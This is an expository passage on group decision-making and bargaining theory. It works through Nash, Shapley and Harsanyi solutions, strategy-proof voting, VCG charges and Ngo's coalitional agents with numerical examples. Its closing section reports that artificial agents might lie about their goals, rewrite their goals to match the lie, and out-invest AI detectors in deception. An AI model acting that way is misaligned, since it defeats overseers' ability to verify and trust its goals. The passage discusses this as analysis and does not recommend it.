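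Ann, Ben and Cal's frontier is flat between P and Q. They could keep the weights of 1 and 1.03 for Ann and Ben and toss a biased coin to set Cal's. With a 17% chance, Cal's weight would be slightly below 1.57 and their machine would choose P. Otherwise, Cal's weight would be slightly above 1.57 and the machine would choose Q. Either machine would satisfy the independence axiom, and the members would still get the lottery they bargained for.

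The reply is correct for members who satisfy the vNM axioms and share the same beliefs, as long as they can settle a complete policy in advance. (If their beliefs differ, the weights change with the evidence, by Critch's theorem.) It also shows that such members should apply the product once, to whole policies, rather than separately to each decision.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben will have 12 hours to bake. A cake will take one hour if it is for one of them and two hours if it is for the other, and a fair coin decides whose cakes are quicker. If they maximise the product of their utilities after the toss, they spend six hours on each person's cakes, so one gets six cakes and the other gets three. Before the toss, each can therefore expect 4.5. If they instead maximise the product of their expected utilities before the toss, they agree to bake only the quicker cakes. One of them will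 get 12 and the other none, so each can expect six. A machine that adds their utilities with equal weights would also bake only the quicker cakes.

Ngo accepts this reasoning for ideal bargainers. He objects that it fails quickly in less ideal conditions, since each person has a reason to misstate what their cakes cost, and whoever gets none has a reason to back out. The members also cannot list every decision that a machine will face. Weights that suit the decisions they foresaw may give everything to one member in a decision they did not foresee. Using the product for each decision guarantees both members a share, but in the baking example it leaves each of them with 1.5 fewer cakes in expectation.

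## Checking what subgroups could get on their own

Nash's solution compares an agreement with a single alternative, in which the talks fail for everyone. In a group of three or more, some members may be able to leave together. Suppose any two of Ann, Ben and Cal can carry out a plan without the third, who then gets nothing. Ann and Ben could adopt P by themselves and get 100 and 90, so they would have no reason to accept Nash's lottery, which gives them 66.7 and 65.0.

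A coalition is a subset of the members that can act together without the rest. Kaneko and Wooders explain in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* that cooperative game theory starts from a list of what each coalition can achieve. An outcome is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by acting alone.

Here P is the only outcome in the core. Every other plan or lottery gives Ann less than 100 and Ben less than 90, so they would leave. Nobody would leave if the group chose P, because Ann and Ben have their best possible results and Cal would get nothing alone. So a group that wants to choose Q, perhaps because it gives Cal a weight of 1.8, has to check what Ann and Ben could get without Cal. They would stay under Q if they could get no more than 60 each, or if a contract stopped them from leaving.

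### When members can pay each other

Cal's position improves if members can make side payments. Suppose the utilities are sums of money, so that a coalition can divide its total however it likes. A coalition's value is the largest total it can obtain.

| Coalition | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | P | 190 |
| Ann and Cal | Q or R | 110 |
| Ben and Cal | Q or R | 110 |
| All three | P | 195 |
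| One member | None | 0 |

The core is now empty. To keep every pair from leaving, the group would have to give Ann and Ben at least 190 between them, Ann and Cal at least 110, and Ben and Cal at least 110. These amounts add up to 410 and count each member twice, so the group would need at least 205, but it has only 195.

Without a binding contract, the members could go on making each other better offers indefinitely:

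1. Ann and Ben agree to take 95 each, which leaves Cal with nothing.
2. Cal offers Ann 100 to leave Ben, and keeps 10.
3. Ben offers Cal 20 to leave Ann, and keeps 90.
4. Ann offers Ben 95, and they are back where they started.

A loss from leaving can stop this. If any pair that leaves loses 6⅔, meeting all three demands takes a total of 195, which is what the group has. The only division that meets them all gives Ann and Ben 91⅔ each and Cal 11⅔.

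### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide the money. If the members join the group one at a time, each could be paid the amount by which their arrival raises the coalition's value. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of arrival | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 0 | 190 | 5 |
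| Ann, Cal, Ben | 0 | 85 | 110 |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | 190 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | 85 | 0 | 110 |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 110 | 85 | 0 |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | 85 | 110 | 0 |
| Average | 78.3 | 78.3 | 38.3 |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It divides the whole amount, gives equal shares to members who contribute equally to every coalition, and gives nothing to a member who never adds anything. The fourth condition is that if the group carries out two separate projects, each member's share of the combined value is the sum of their shares from the two.

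These conditions don't ensure that anyone will stay. The Shapley value gives Ann and Ben about 156.7 together, less than the 190 they could get without Cal. The problem can remain even when the core is not empty. If the whole group were worth 205, the only division in the core would be 95, 95 and 15, but the Shapley value would give Ann and Ben 81.7 each. The Shapley value would be in the core only if the group were worth at least 245. It is a reasonable way to reward contributions, but a group that uses it still needs a way to hold members to the agreement.

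### Finding the weights without side payments

Most groups cannot settle everything with money. *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963) extended Nash's solution to such groups by supposing that every coalition promises its members a dividend. A member's final payoff is the sum of the dividends from all the coalitions they belong to.

With side payments, each coalition pays all its members the same dividend, and a member's dividends add up to their Shapley value. Ann and Ben's coalition pays them 95 each, and the other two pairs pay 55 to each member. The pairs' dividends total 410, but the group has only 195, so the whole group's dividend is (195 − 410)/3, or about −71.7, per member. Ann gets 95 + 55 − 71.7 = 78.3.

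Without side payments, Harsanyi multiplies each member's dividend by that member's weight and sets the results equal. Each coalition can promise only what it could deliver. The weights must also be such that the whole group's outcome has the largest weighted sum of utilities.

Shapley's 1969 method is simpler:

1. Choose a weight for each member and pretend that weighted utility is money.
2. Work out every coalition's value in this imaginary money, and then the Shapley value.
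3. Divide each member's share by that member's weight to turn it back into utility. If an available plan or lottery gives the members exactly these utilities, it is the solution. If not, try other weights.

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley required the outcome, like Nash's point, to be both equitable and efficient for the same scaling factors. An outcome is equitable in this sense if it matches the Shapley value. The game theorist Robert Aumann points out that Nash's solutions for two people, with and without threats, are special cases of Shapley's.

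For Ann, Ben and Cal, the right weights are about 1, 1.09 and 1.62. The whole group is then worth 206.2 in the imaginary money, and its members' shares are 76.1, 78.6 and 51.5. Converted back into utility, these shares are 76.1, 72.1 and 31.9, which is what the members get from a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of Q.

We can also read the weights as prices. Moving one percentage point of probability from Q to P gives Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.3 but takes 0.45 from Cal. At these weights, Ann's and Ben's gains are together worth about 0.73, and so is Cal's loss. If the members could buy and sell such small changes, nobody would owe anything at the solution because everyone already has their Shapley value, so it doesn't matter that the money is imaginary.

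| Solution | Chance of P | Chance of Q | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 17% | 83% | 66.7 | 65.0 | 42.4 |
| Shapley (1969) | 40% | 60% | 76.1 | 72.1 | 31.9 |
| Harsanyi (1963) | 44% | 56% | 77.7 | 73.3 | 30.1 |
| Core | 100% | 0% | 100 | 90 | 5 |

Both methods move the group towards P, because Ann and Ben have the most valuable coalition, but neither gives them as much as they could get by leaving. *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* notes that both methods agree with Nash's when there are only two members. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) gives axioms for Harsanyi's solution that look identical to Aumann's axioms for Shapley's. The two solutions still differ, because Harsanyi's specifies a payoff for the members of every coalition and Shapley's only for the whole group.

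This difference matters when a coalition could not share its value among its members. Under Shapley's method, Ann and Cal's coalition is worth 143.9, its weighted total under R. Splitting that total equally would give Ann a utility of 72 and Cal 44.5, but no lottery between the plans gives them both that much. Under Harsanyi's solution, the pair promises 67.6 to Ann and 41.5 to Cal, which they could get from a 19% chance of P and an 81% chance of Q.

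In 1980 the economist Alvin Roth published an example in which this seems to make Shapley's method give a bad result. In one version, Ann and Ben can get 50 each by working together. Either of them can work with Cal instead, but would then get only 20 while Cal gets 80. The whole group can only choose one of these three partnerships, or hold a lottery among them. Ann and Ben want to work with each other. But with equal weights every pair has a total of 100, so Shapley's method gives all three members 33.3.

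In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart applied Harsanyi's solution to Roth's example and a similar one by Wayne Shafer, and found that the difficulties disappeared. In the version above, Harsanyi's solution gives Ann and Ben 43.3 each and Cal 13.3. If working with Cal were worth almost nothing to either of them, Cal would get almost nothing. This is a good reason to prefer Harsanyi's solution when members cannot pay each other, though it is harder to calculate.

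### Threats

These calculations assume that outsiders cannot affect what a coalition gets. When they can, we might define the coalition's value as the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. But this assumes that the others would hurt the coalition as much as they could, even if that left them much worse off.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* illustrates the problem with two hot-dog sellers. Suppose Alice would earn $200 alone at the beach or $100 alone at the airport, and Bob would earn half as much as her in either place. If they go to the same place, each earns half what they would earn there alone. Their total is largest, at $250, if Alice goes to the beach and Bob goes to the airport.

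Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed a way to divide this total. Their rule starts from a hypothetical game in which Alice and Bob each try to maximise their own earnings minus the other's. Both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn $100 and Bob $50. The rule preserves this $50 difference, so she gets $150 of the $250 and he gets $100. To reach this split, she pays him $50 to stay at the airport.

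Now suppose Bob could wreck Alice's cart at a cost of $10 to himself. In a fight, she would earn nothing and he would lose $10, so her lead would be only $10. The rule now gives her $130 and him $120. Bob gains $20 because he could wreck the cart, even though he never does.

In a larger group, we imagine such a fight for every way of dividing the members into two opposing coalitions. Each side tries to maximise its own total minus the other side's, and every member's payoff depends on the results of all these fights. Harsanyi's 1963 model also lets coalitions choose their threats. He showed that it doesn't matter which member chooses for a coalition, because even a member who cared only about their own final payoff would pick the threat that is best for the whole coalition.

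Like Nash's theory of threats, this rule rewards people for being able to hurt each other. This is a problem especially among strangers who share no norms against such threats. Decent people may not make them. If Bob cares about Alice, his utility already reflects the harm to her, and the norm against wrecking carts is an agreement that few people want to reopen. The safer starting point is again what each coalition could get if everyone else left it alone. Ann and Ben could still point out that they can carry out P without Cal, but Bob could not demand anything from Alice for leaving her cart intact.

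### Adding in stages

Coalitions also matter when nobody wants to leave, because large groups often combine their members' preferences in stages. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) mentions that countries decide for their citizens and the European Union decides for its member states. Such a group needs to know whether combining preferences in stages changes the result.

The natural requirement is the extended Pareto condition. If two coalitions with no members in common both find x at least as good as y, their union must too. If one of them also prefers x to y, the union must prefer x as well. The condition concerns what coalitions prefer, not what they could do alone. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) traces it to a 1974 paper by Shapley and Martin Shubik.

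Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, start with coalitions of two. Each member can rank all lotteries, but a pair may be unable to compare one member's gains with the other's. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to count their units equally, and Ben and Cal agree that one of Cal's units counts for 1.8 of Ben's. Ann and Cal have never discussed the matter. The extended Pareto condition settles it for them:

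- Ann and Ben's coalition and Cal together make up the whole group. By the argument of Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the coalition's utility and Cal's, so Ann and Ben have equal weights in it.
- Ben and Cal's coalition and Ann also make up the whole group, so Cal's weight must be 1.8 times Ben's.

The group's weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.8, and it chooses Q. To rank every pair of lotteries, Ann and Cal's coalition must also use weights of 1 and 1.8.

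Baucells and Shapley compare this to the absence of arbitrage in a currency market. If Ann and Cal had agreed on 1.2 instead of 1.8, we could exchange one of Ann's units for 0.83 of Cal's, then exchange Cal's for 1.5 of Ben's, and Ben's for 1.5 of Ann's. No set of weights for the whole group would fit all three agreements.

A group of n members needs only n − 1 such agreements, as long as they link everyone together. This is a practical way to set weights, because people who know each other well can make the comparisons. Ann and Cal could be strangers if both know Ben. But an error in one comparison affects everyone linked through it, so it helps to ask a few more pairs than necessary and check whether their answers are consistent.

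Baucells and Samet extend the result to overlapping coalitions of any size. If Ann and Ben can jointly rank every pair of lotteries, and so can Ben, Cal and Dee, then all four can too, because Ben's weight in both coalitions puts their weights on a common scale. The theorem requires that, for each member, there are two lotteries that differ in utility only for that member. Without this condition, the result can fail. In their example, the utilities of four members are independent in any group of three but not in the group of four. A coalition of two and an overlapping coalition of three can each rank every pair of lotteries, but the whole group can't.

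When the theorem applies, the same weights work for the whole group and for every coalition made up of some of the overlapping committees. Adding utilities in stages then gives the same result as adding them all at once.

The result can change if the group rescales a coalition's total before the next stage. Suppose the group uses relative utilitarianism within each coalition, and then again to combine the coalitions' totals, with every scale running from 0 to 100.

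| Stages | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 209.1 | 217.6 | 216.1 | Q |
| Ann and Ben first, then Cal | 109.1 | 154.2 | 158.1 | R |
| Ann and Cal first, then Ben | 170.4 | 164.0 | 161.1 | P |
| Ben and Cal first, then Ann | 167.7 | 157.8 | 155.0 | P |

Each plan wins under some arrangement, so whoever draws the boundaries between coalitions can affect the decision. This happens because the second rescaling gives a coalition of two no more influence than a single member. The product has a similar problem. Q wins when we multiply all three gains, but if we represent Ann and Ben by the geometric mean of their gains and multiply it by Cal's gain, R beats Q by 3,025 to 3,000. Coalitions also have to report their utilities, not just their favourite plans. If Ann and Ben's coalition reported only P, and Cal only R, the group would never consider Q.

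### Rules that work for every set of preferences

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, applied the extended Pareto condition to constitutions, which have to set weights for preferences that nobody knows yet. She assumed that a subgroup's preferences depend only on those of its own members, and that the whole group respects any agreement between two subgroups that together include everyone. She concluded that each member's weight can depend only on that member's own preferences. She then added anonymity and a weakened form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and arrived at relative utilitarianism.

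But Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, disproved part of the theorem about the weights in Dhillon's published version. In a companion paper, *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, they say they do not know whether the main result can be repaired.

There they use a simpler condition, which they call separability. It requires the rate at which the group trades Ann's rescaled utility for Ben's to depend only on Ann's and Ben's preferences. The extended Pareto condition implies this, because Ann and Ben's coalition has to set the rate without using anyone else's preferences.

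With a third member, separability is enough to show that each member's weight depends only on that member's own preferences. The rate between Ann and Cal equals the rate between Ann and Ben multiplied by the rate between Ben and Cal. If we hold Ben's preferences fixed, the first factor depends only on Ann's preferences and the second only on Cal's, so we can give each of them a weight based only on their own preferences.

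Börgers and Choo then derive relative utilitarianism with two further axioms similar to Dhillon's. Their proof covers most sets of preferences and requires more than six times as many options as members.

Separability excludes some rules a group might want, such as a constitution that protects minorities by giving extra weight to members whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. Harsanyi's theorem allows this, but Ann and Ben could not work out their relative weights without knowing whether Cal agrees with either of them. A group that wants such protection has to collect everyone's preferences before it sets any weights.

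## Getting honest reports, or doing without them

Every rule so far uses the members' rankings or utilities, and a group usually has to get these by asking. Members who know the rule may have a reason to lie. With honest reports, relative utilitarianism gives Q 217.6, R 216.1 and P 209.1, so Q wins. If Ann reports 40 for both Q and R, instead of her true 60 and 55, Q's total falls to 197.6 and R's to 201.1. P then wins with 209.1, and Ann gets 100 instead of 60.

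The others can do the same. If only Cal lies, reporting 80 for Q instead of 90.9 on the 0–100 scale, R wins and Cal gets 55 instead of 50. If all three report 100 for their favourite and 0 for everything else, P beats R by 200 to 100. The rule then becomes a vote for favourites, and nobody can tell from the reports that Q was a compromise.

Other rules have the same weakness. Under a plain sum, Cal can make R win by tripling every number. Rescaling stops that lie but doesn't stop Ann's. Under the Nash product, Ann has to tell a bigger lie, reporting about 14 or less for both Q and R if the group is choosing among the plans without lotteries.

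Rankings can be false too. In the earlier Borda count example, Q won instead of P when Cal's list changed. If the new list is a lie, it gets Cal 50 instead of 5. Such lies are the practical argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Borda count violates.

### Rules that never reward a lie

A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that very few voting rules have this property. As Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem, it applies to a rule if:

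- members submit rankings, and may submit any ranking;
- the rule picks a single option without using chance;
- at least three options can win.

Such a rule either sometimes rewards lying or has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that the theorem fails for two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, and that it does not cover rules that use chance. Börgers and Smith (2011), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, state the result for any procedure in which each member always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so more elaborate ballots don't help.

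Chance does help a little. Suppose the group puts everyone's ballot in a hat, draws one and adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then its owner gets whatever it names, so nobody gains by lying. This rule is a random dictatorship. In an unpublished paper of 1980, Aanund Hylland proved that a group can do no better even if members report utilities. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give the conditions:

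- There are at least three options, and a finite number of them.
- Members report vNM utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. They may have any utilities that give them a single favourite.
- The rule returns a lottery, and members judge lotteries by expected utility.
- An option that is everybody's favourite wins for certain.

A rule that meets these conditions is strategy-proof only if it is a random dictatorship, in which each member's chance of being dictator is fixed in advance.

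Dutta and colleagues also give a simpler proof than Hylland's. For two members and three options, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose Ann's favourite is P and Ben's is R, but Ben likes P almost as much. He could name P as his favourite and get it for certain. Honesty must be about as good for him, so Q can have almost no chance. The chance of Ann's favourite turns out to be close to a fixed number λ, whichever options are the favourites, and the chance of Ben's is close to 1 − λ. The same is true if Ann is the one who is almost indifferent.
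2. Raising one option's utility in a member's report cannot lower that option's chance. If it did, a member with one of the two utility functions would gain by reporting the other.
3. Now suppose Q has some chance although it is nobody's favourite. By step 2, it keeps that chance if Ann and Ben both raise it until it is almost as good as their favourites. Call the chances of the three options p, q and r.
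4. Imagine that Ann's real favourite is Q, with P almost as good and R worst. By step 1, honesty gives her Q with chance λ and R otherwise. If she pretends that P is her favourite, she gets P or Q with chance p + q. So λ must be at least p + q. The same argument for Ben shows that 1 − λ must be at least q + r. Adding these gives 1 ≥ p + q + r + q = 1 + q, so q is zero.

The proof shows a drawback of requiring honesty, which is that an option has no chance of being chosen if it is nobody's favourite. Dutta and colleagues imagine a thousand voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never picks.

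For Ann, Ben and Cal, drawing a ballot gives P a two-thirds chance and R a one-third chance. Their expected utilities are 85, 78.3 and 21.7. A lottery with a 62.7% chance of P and a 37.3% chance of Q would give them 85.1, 78.8 and 21.8, which is slightly better for all three. Gibbard proved that when members submit rankings, the only strategy-proof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another one is a plain dictatorship.

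A group can give compromises a chance if it drops the requirement that a unanimous favourite must win. In another of Gibbard's schemes, the group draws two options at random and takes a majority vote between them. In our example, P then has a chance of 1/2, Q 1/3 and R 1/6. But P's chance would still be only 1/2 if it were everyone's favourite, because the draw leaves it out half the time.

There are two other ways around Hylland's theorem. Dutta and colleagues found that other rules become possible if members cannot perceive very small differences in utility, although these rules approach a random dictatorship as the smallest perceptible difference shrinks. Börgers and Smith let a member's best report depend on what that member believes about the others. They prove that when there are two members, either of whom could become dictator, some procedure always gives each member at least as much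 expected utility as a random dictatorship, and sometimes more. But this expected utility is calculated from each member's own beliefs. If we judge by what members actually get, no procedure reliably raises the sum of their utilities.

### Charging members for their influence

Charging members money is a better solution. Suppose the utilities in the original table are sums of money, so that paying 15 lowers a member's utility by 15. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, picks the plan with the largest reported total. It then charges each member the amount by which their presence reduces the total for everyone else.

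| | Others' best total without this member | Others' total under P | Charge | Utility minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 110 (Q or R) | 95 | 15 | 85 |
| Ben | 110 (Q or R) | 105 | 5 | 85 |
| Cal | 190 (P) | 190 | 0 | 5 |

P wins with 195. Without Ann, the group would have chosen Q or R, which are worth 15 more than P to Ben and Cal together, so she pays 15. Cal pays nothing because P would have won anyway.

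To see why honesty is best, write out what Ann ends up with:

her true utility for the chosen plan + the others' reported total for it − 110.

She cannot affect the 110, which depends only on Ben's and Cal's reports, so she wants the plan with the largest sum of the first two terms. The group chooses the plan with the largest reported total, so if she tells the truth, it chooses the plan she wants, whatever Ben and Cal report. Cal could make R win by reporting 86 for it instead of 55, but would then have to pay 190 − 110 = 80 for a plan worth 55.

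In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a wider family, the Groves mechanisms, in which any amount that depends only on the others' reports can replace the 110. Under mild conditions, these are the only rules that always choose the option with the largest total and always make the truth a best report.

The group collects 20 in charges, but it cannot simply return an equal share of 6⅔ to each member, because Ann could then increase her refund by lying. If she reports 80 for Q instead of 60, P still wins, by 195 to 190, and her own charge is still 15. But Ben's charge rises from 5 to 25, so the group collects 40 and Ann's share doubles to 13⅓.

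Refunds that depend only on other people's reports avoid this, but in general they cannot return all the money. This is most awkward when the group has no natural recipient for it. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) give the example of airlines that share out take-off slots with no seller to pay, and look for ways to keep the payments small.

Charges are also vulnerable to collusion. If Ann adds 5 to her report for P and Ben adds 15 to his, P still wins and neither pays anything. Two colluding members can even impose a plan that is worse overall. Suppose Cal's utilities were 1.8 times as large, so that Q had the largest honest total. If Ann and Ben each added 100 to their reports for P, P would win and neither would pay. Listokin, who considers the rule as an alternative to shareholder voting and similar arrangements, lists collusion among its drawbacks, along with the need for "pools" to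 disperse the revenue.

### Balancing the budget

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, showed that a group can keep all the money if it asks for less. Honesty need not be best whatever the others do, only on average and when the others are honest. Each member receives the total utility that the others can expect, given that member's report, and the other members share the cost equally. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, call these expected-externality payments.

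Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a project from which she would gain either 10 or 30 and he would lose either 5 or 20. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. The project is worthwhile unless Ann gains 10 and Ben loses 20. Without payments, Ann would claim 30 even if her gain were 10, and Ben would claim 20 even if his loss were 5.

If Ann says 30, the project always goes ahead and Ben's expected loss is 12.5. If she says 10, it goes ahead only when he loses 5, so his expected loss is 2.5. She should therefore pay 10 more for saying 30. Ann's expected gain is 20 if Ben says 5 and 15 if he says 20, so he should receive 5 more for saying 5. Leaving out a fixed payment that doesn't affect anyone's incentives, we get the following arrangement.

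| | Ben says he would lose 5 | Ben says he would lose 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says she would gain 30 | Project, and Ann pays Ben 15 | Project, and Ann pays Ben 10 |
| Ann says she would gain 10 | Project, and Ann pays Ben 5 | No project and no payment |

If Ann gains 10, she can expect 2.5 from reporting honestly and −2.5 from claiming 30. The other three cases work out the same way, and no money leaves the group.

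But the arrangement depends on what members believe. If Ann knew that Ben would lose only 5, she would always say 10, because the project would go ahead anyway and she would save 10. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume that a member's beliefs about the others do not depend on that member's own preferences, an assumption they admit is very restrictive. They also prove that a weaker condition is enough when each member has a finite number of possible preferences.

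A member may also refuse to take part. If Ben's loss is 20, he expects to end up 5 worse off than with no project. A fixed payment from Ann cannot solve this, because he would need at least 5, and if her gain is 10 she could afford only 2.5. If they sign the contract before either knows their own figure, a fixed payment can make signing worthwhile for both.

All these payments work only if utility rises in proportion to money. If a dollar matters less to Ann than to Cal because she is richer, her report in dollars overstates her interests. Many groups, such as states negotiating over territory or the parts of a single agent, have no suitable money.

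### Agreeing on a procedure instead of a utility function

Richard Ngo went further in 2025, arguing that agents who merge should adopt an incentive-compatible decision procedure, one that each of them does best by following, rather than build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. His reason is that agents usually have to ask each other for their utilities and cannot trust the answers. He calls a merged agent that uses such a procedure a coalitional agent.

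His best-known example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The cutter can always secure half the cake, by their own valuation, without knowing anything about the other person. Ngo also lists simpler arrangements. Members could divide responsibilities, so that each decides one type of question alone. They could pick a member at random for each decision, vote between two options, or let one member choose which of the others to delegate to. They could also use different methods for different decisions.

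These procedures have an advantage that a list of agreed outcomes lacks, since they still work when the group faces a decision nobody foresaw. Ngo suggests that members bargain over the procedure itself, perhaps using Nash's solution. He compares four forms that a merged agent could take:

| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy | Pareto optimal | Does not extend to new problems |
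| A maximiser of expected utility | Obeys the expected-utility axioms | Inflexible, and gives no method for building it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and members can build it | Breaks down under strategic behaviour, hard to reason about |
| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable under strategic behaviour | Hard to design or reason about |

The last row does not fully hold for some of his examples. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ann likes both equally, and Ben likes only chocolate. If Ann knows Ben's tastes, she can cut one piece with 51% of the chocolate and nothing else. Ben will take it, leaving her almost three quarters of the cake. The procedure lets each of them secure at least half by their own valuation, but Ann's best cut still depends on what she knows about Ben.

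When members each decide separate matters, they have little to lie about, but the group can miss an outcome that everyone prefers. In the earlier dispute over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, if Ann and Ben each decide what they read, Ben reads the book and Ann doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Delegation can let one member dictate the outcome. If Ann may let either Ben or Cal choose the plan, she will pick Ben because he also wants P.

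Ngo describes his ideas as vague and tentative, and says he knows of little work on bargaining over procedures. He concedes that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, which makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of an agent maximising a known utility function. As a remedy, he suggests a merged agent in which a prediction market would supply the beliefs, an auction would decide which member's plan to carry out, and a vote would settle the values. He conjectures, without proof, that agents who bargained well would often arrive at something like this. One reader objected that a member might bid more than a plan was worth to mislead the others and gain later.

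### Random ballots and the moral parliament

For the vote on values, Ngo favours a random ballot, following Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

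In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter too but clams do not, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. The theory she finds most likely favours the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. Even a large majority has a reason to bargain, because every vote against it has some chance of deciding the outcome.

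Bargaining can also correct the waste we found in a random dictatorship. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each have 100 delegates. Without a deal, P gets 200 votes and R gets 100. Cal's delegates could offer to switch from R to Q if 12 of Ann's and Ben's 200 delegates switch from P to Q. P then has 188 votes and Q has 112, and all three members expect to do slightly better.

But the members no longer vote honestly, and bargaining encourages threats. Cal could threaten to vote for S unless Ann and Ben gave up more votes. A vote for S from Cal would reduce Ann's expected utility from 85 to 66.7. Ngo acknowledges that members have a reason to start from extreme positions so that they can win larger concessions.

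Newberry and Ord also worry that a lottery might select an option with hardly any support. They propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, while the option with the most votes wins. This works for imaginary delegates, whose ignorance we can assume, but real members would soon find out that there is no lottery. In the deal above, P would win with 188 votes and Cal would get nothing for the concession.

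A parliament must also choose how much to decide at once. If it takes one decision at a time, it can miss trades in which each side gives way on what it cares about least, and it can run into majority cycles. If it settles everything in one session, it avoids both problems, but the decision becomes too complicated to make. Members face the same choice between a complete policy and a procedure.

### Verifying goals and building a successor together

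Ngo's critics replied that agents who merge efficiently must end up maximising a weighted sum, as we saw in the discussion of bargaining. He answered that agents cannot build every merger they can imagine. For example, two spouses who divide decisions between them will sometimes act inconsistently because they had no chance to talk. Letting one spouse decide everything, while taking the other's utility into account, would be more efficient. But the other has little reason to trust a dictator to keep doing so, and may accept some inefficiency to keep some power.

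Artificial agents might not need that trust. Tim Freeman proposed a scheme in which one agent proves what program it runs by agreeing to be replaced. Both agents watch the construction of a new agent with the stated program, and the original then hands over its resources and shuts down. If two agents build a joint successor this way, neither is left to break the agreement, so the scheme handles commitment well.

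It handles honesty less well. Ngo points out that the agents can merge their utility functions only if their programs contain explicit ones. If an agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the others can't learn its preferences by watching it being built.

Even an explicit utility function can result from strategy. An agent that lies about its goals can then change them to match the lie and prove that it has the new ones. Ann could change herself so that she really values Q and R at 40. Relative utilitarianism would then choose P on the basis of a true report. By her old standards she loses nothing, because the change affects only her utilities for plans that the group will not choose.

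One answer is to use the goals an agent had before it had any reason to change them. A very capable AI might infer these from records of the agent's training. Ngo doubts this, because an equally capable agent can put as much effort into deception as the AI puts into detecting it, and a sincere change of goals is hard to tell from better deception. Agents could also learn to reveal their inner workings in a way others can check, if the others do the same. As a rough precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union reportedly left some of each other's spies in place during the Cold War, so the spies could report that no attack was under way if a warning system gave a false alarm.

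If verification does work, it may push agents whose goals are hard to state towards simpler ones. Ngo notes that companies can merge fairly easily because they have a simple aim, shareholder value, and that royal marriages could unite countries because the rulers' interests stood in for those of everyone else. Human values are much harder to write down. Some of his critics fear that people, or AIs acting for them, will adopt simpler goals to join a powerful coalition before they understand what they want. Ngo replies that few existing agents would want their goals simplified, so they have a strong reason to cooperate to limit this competition.
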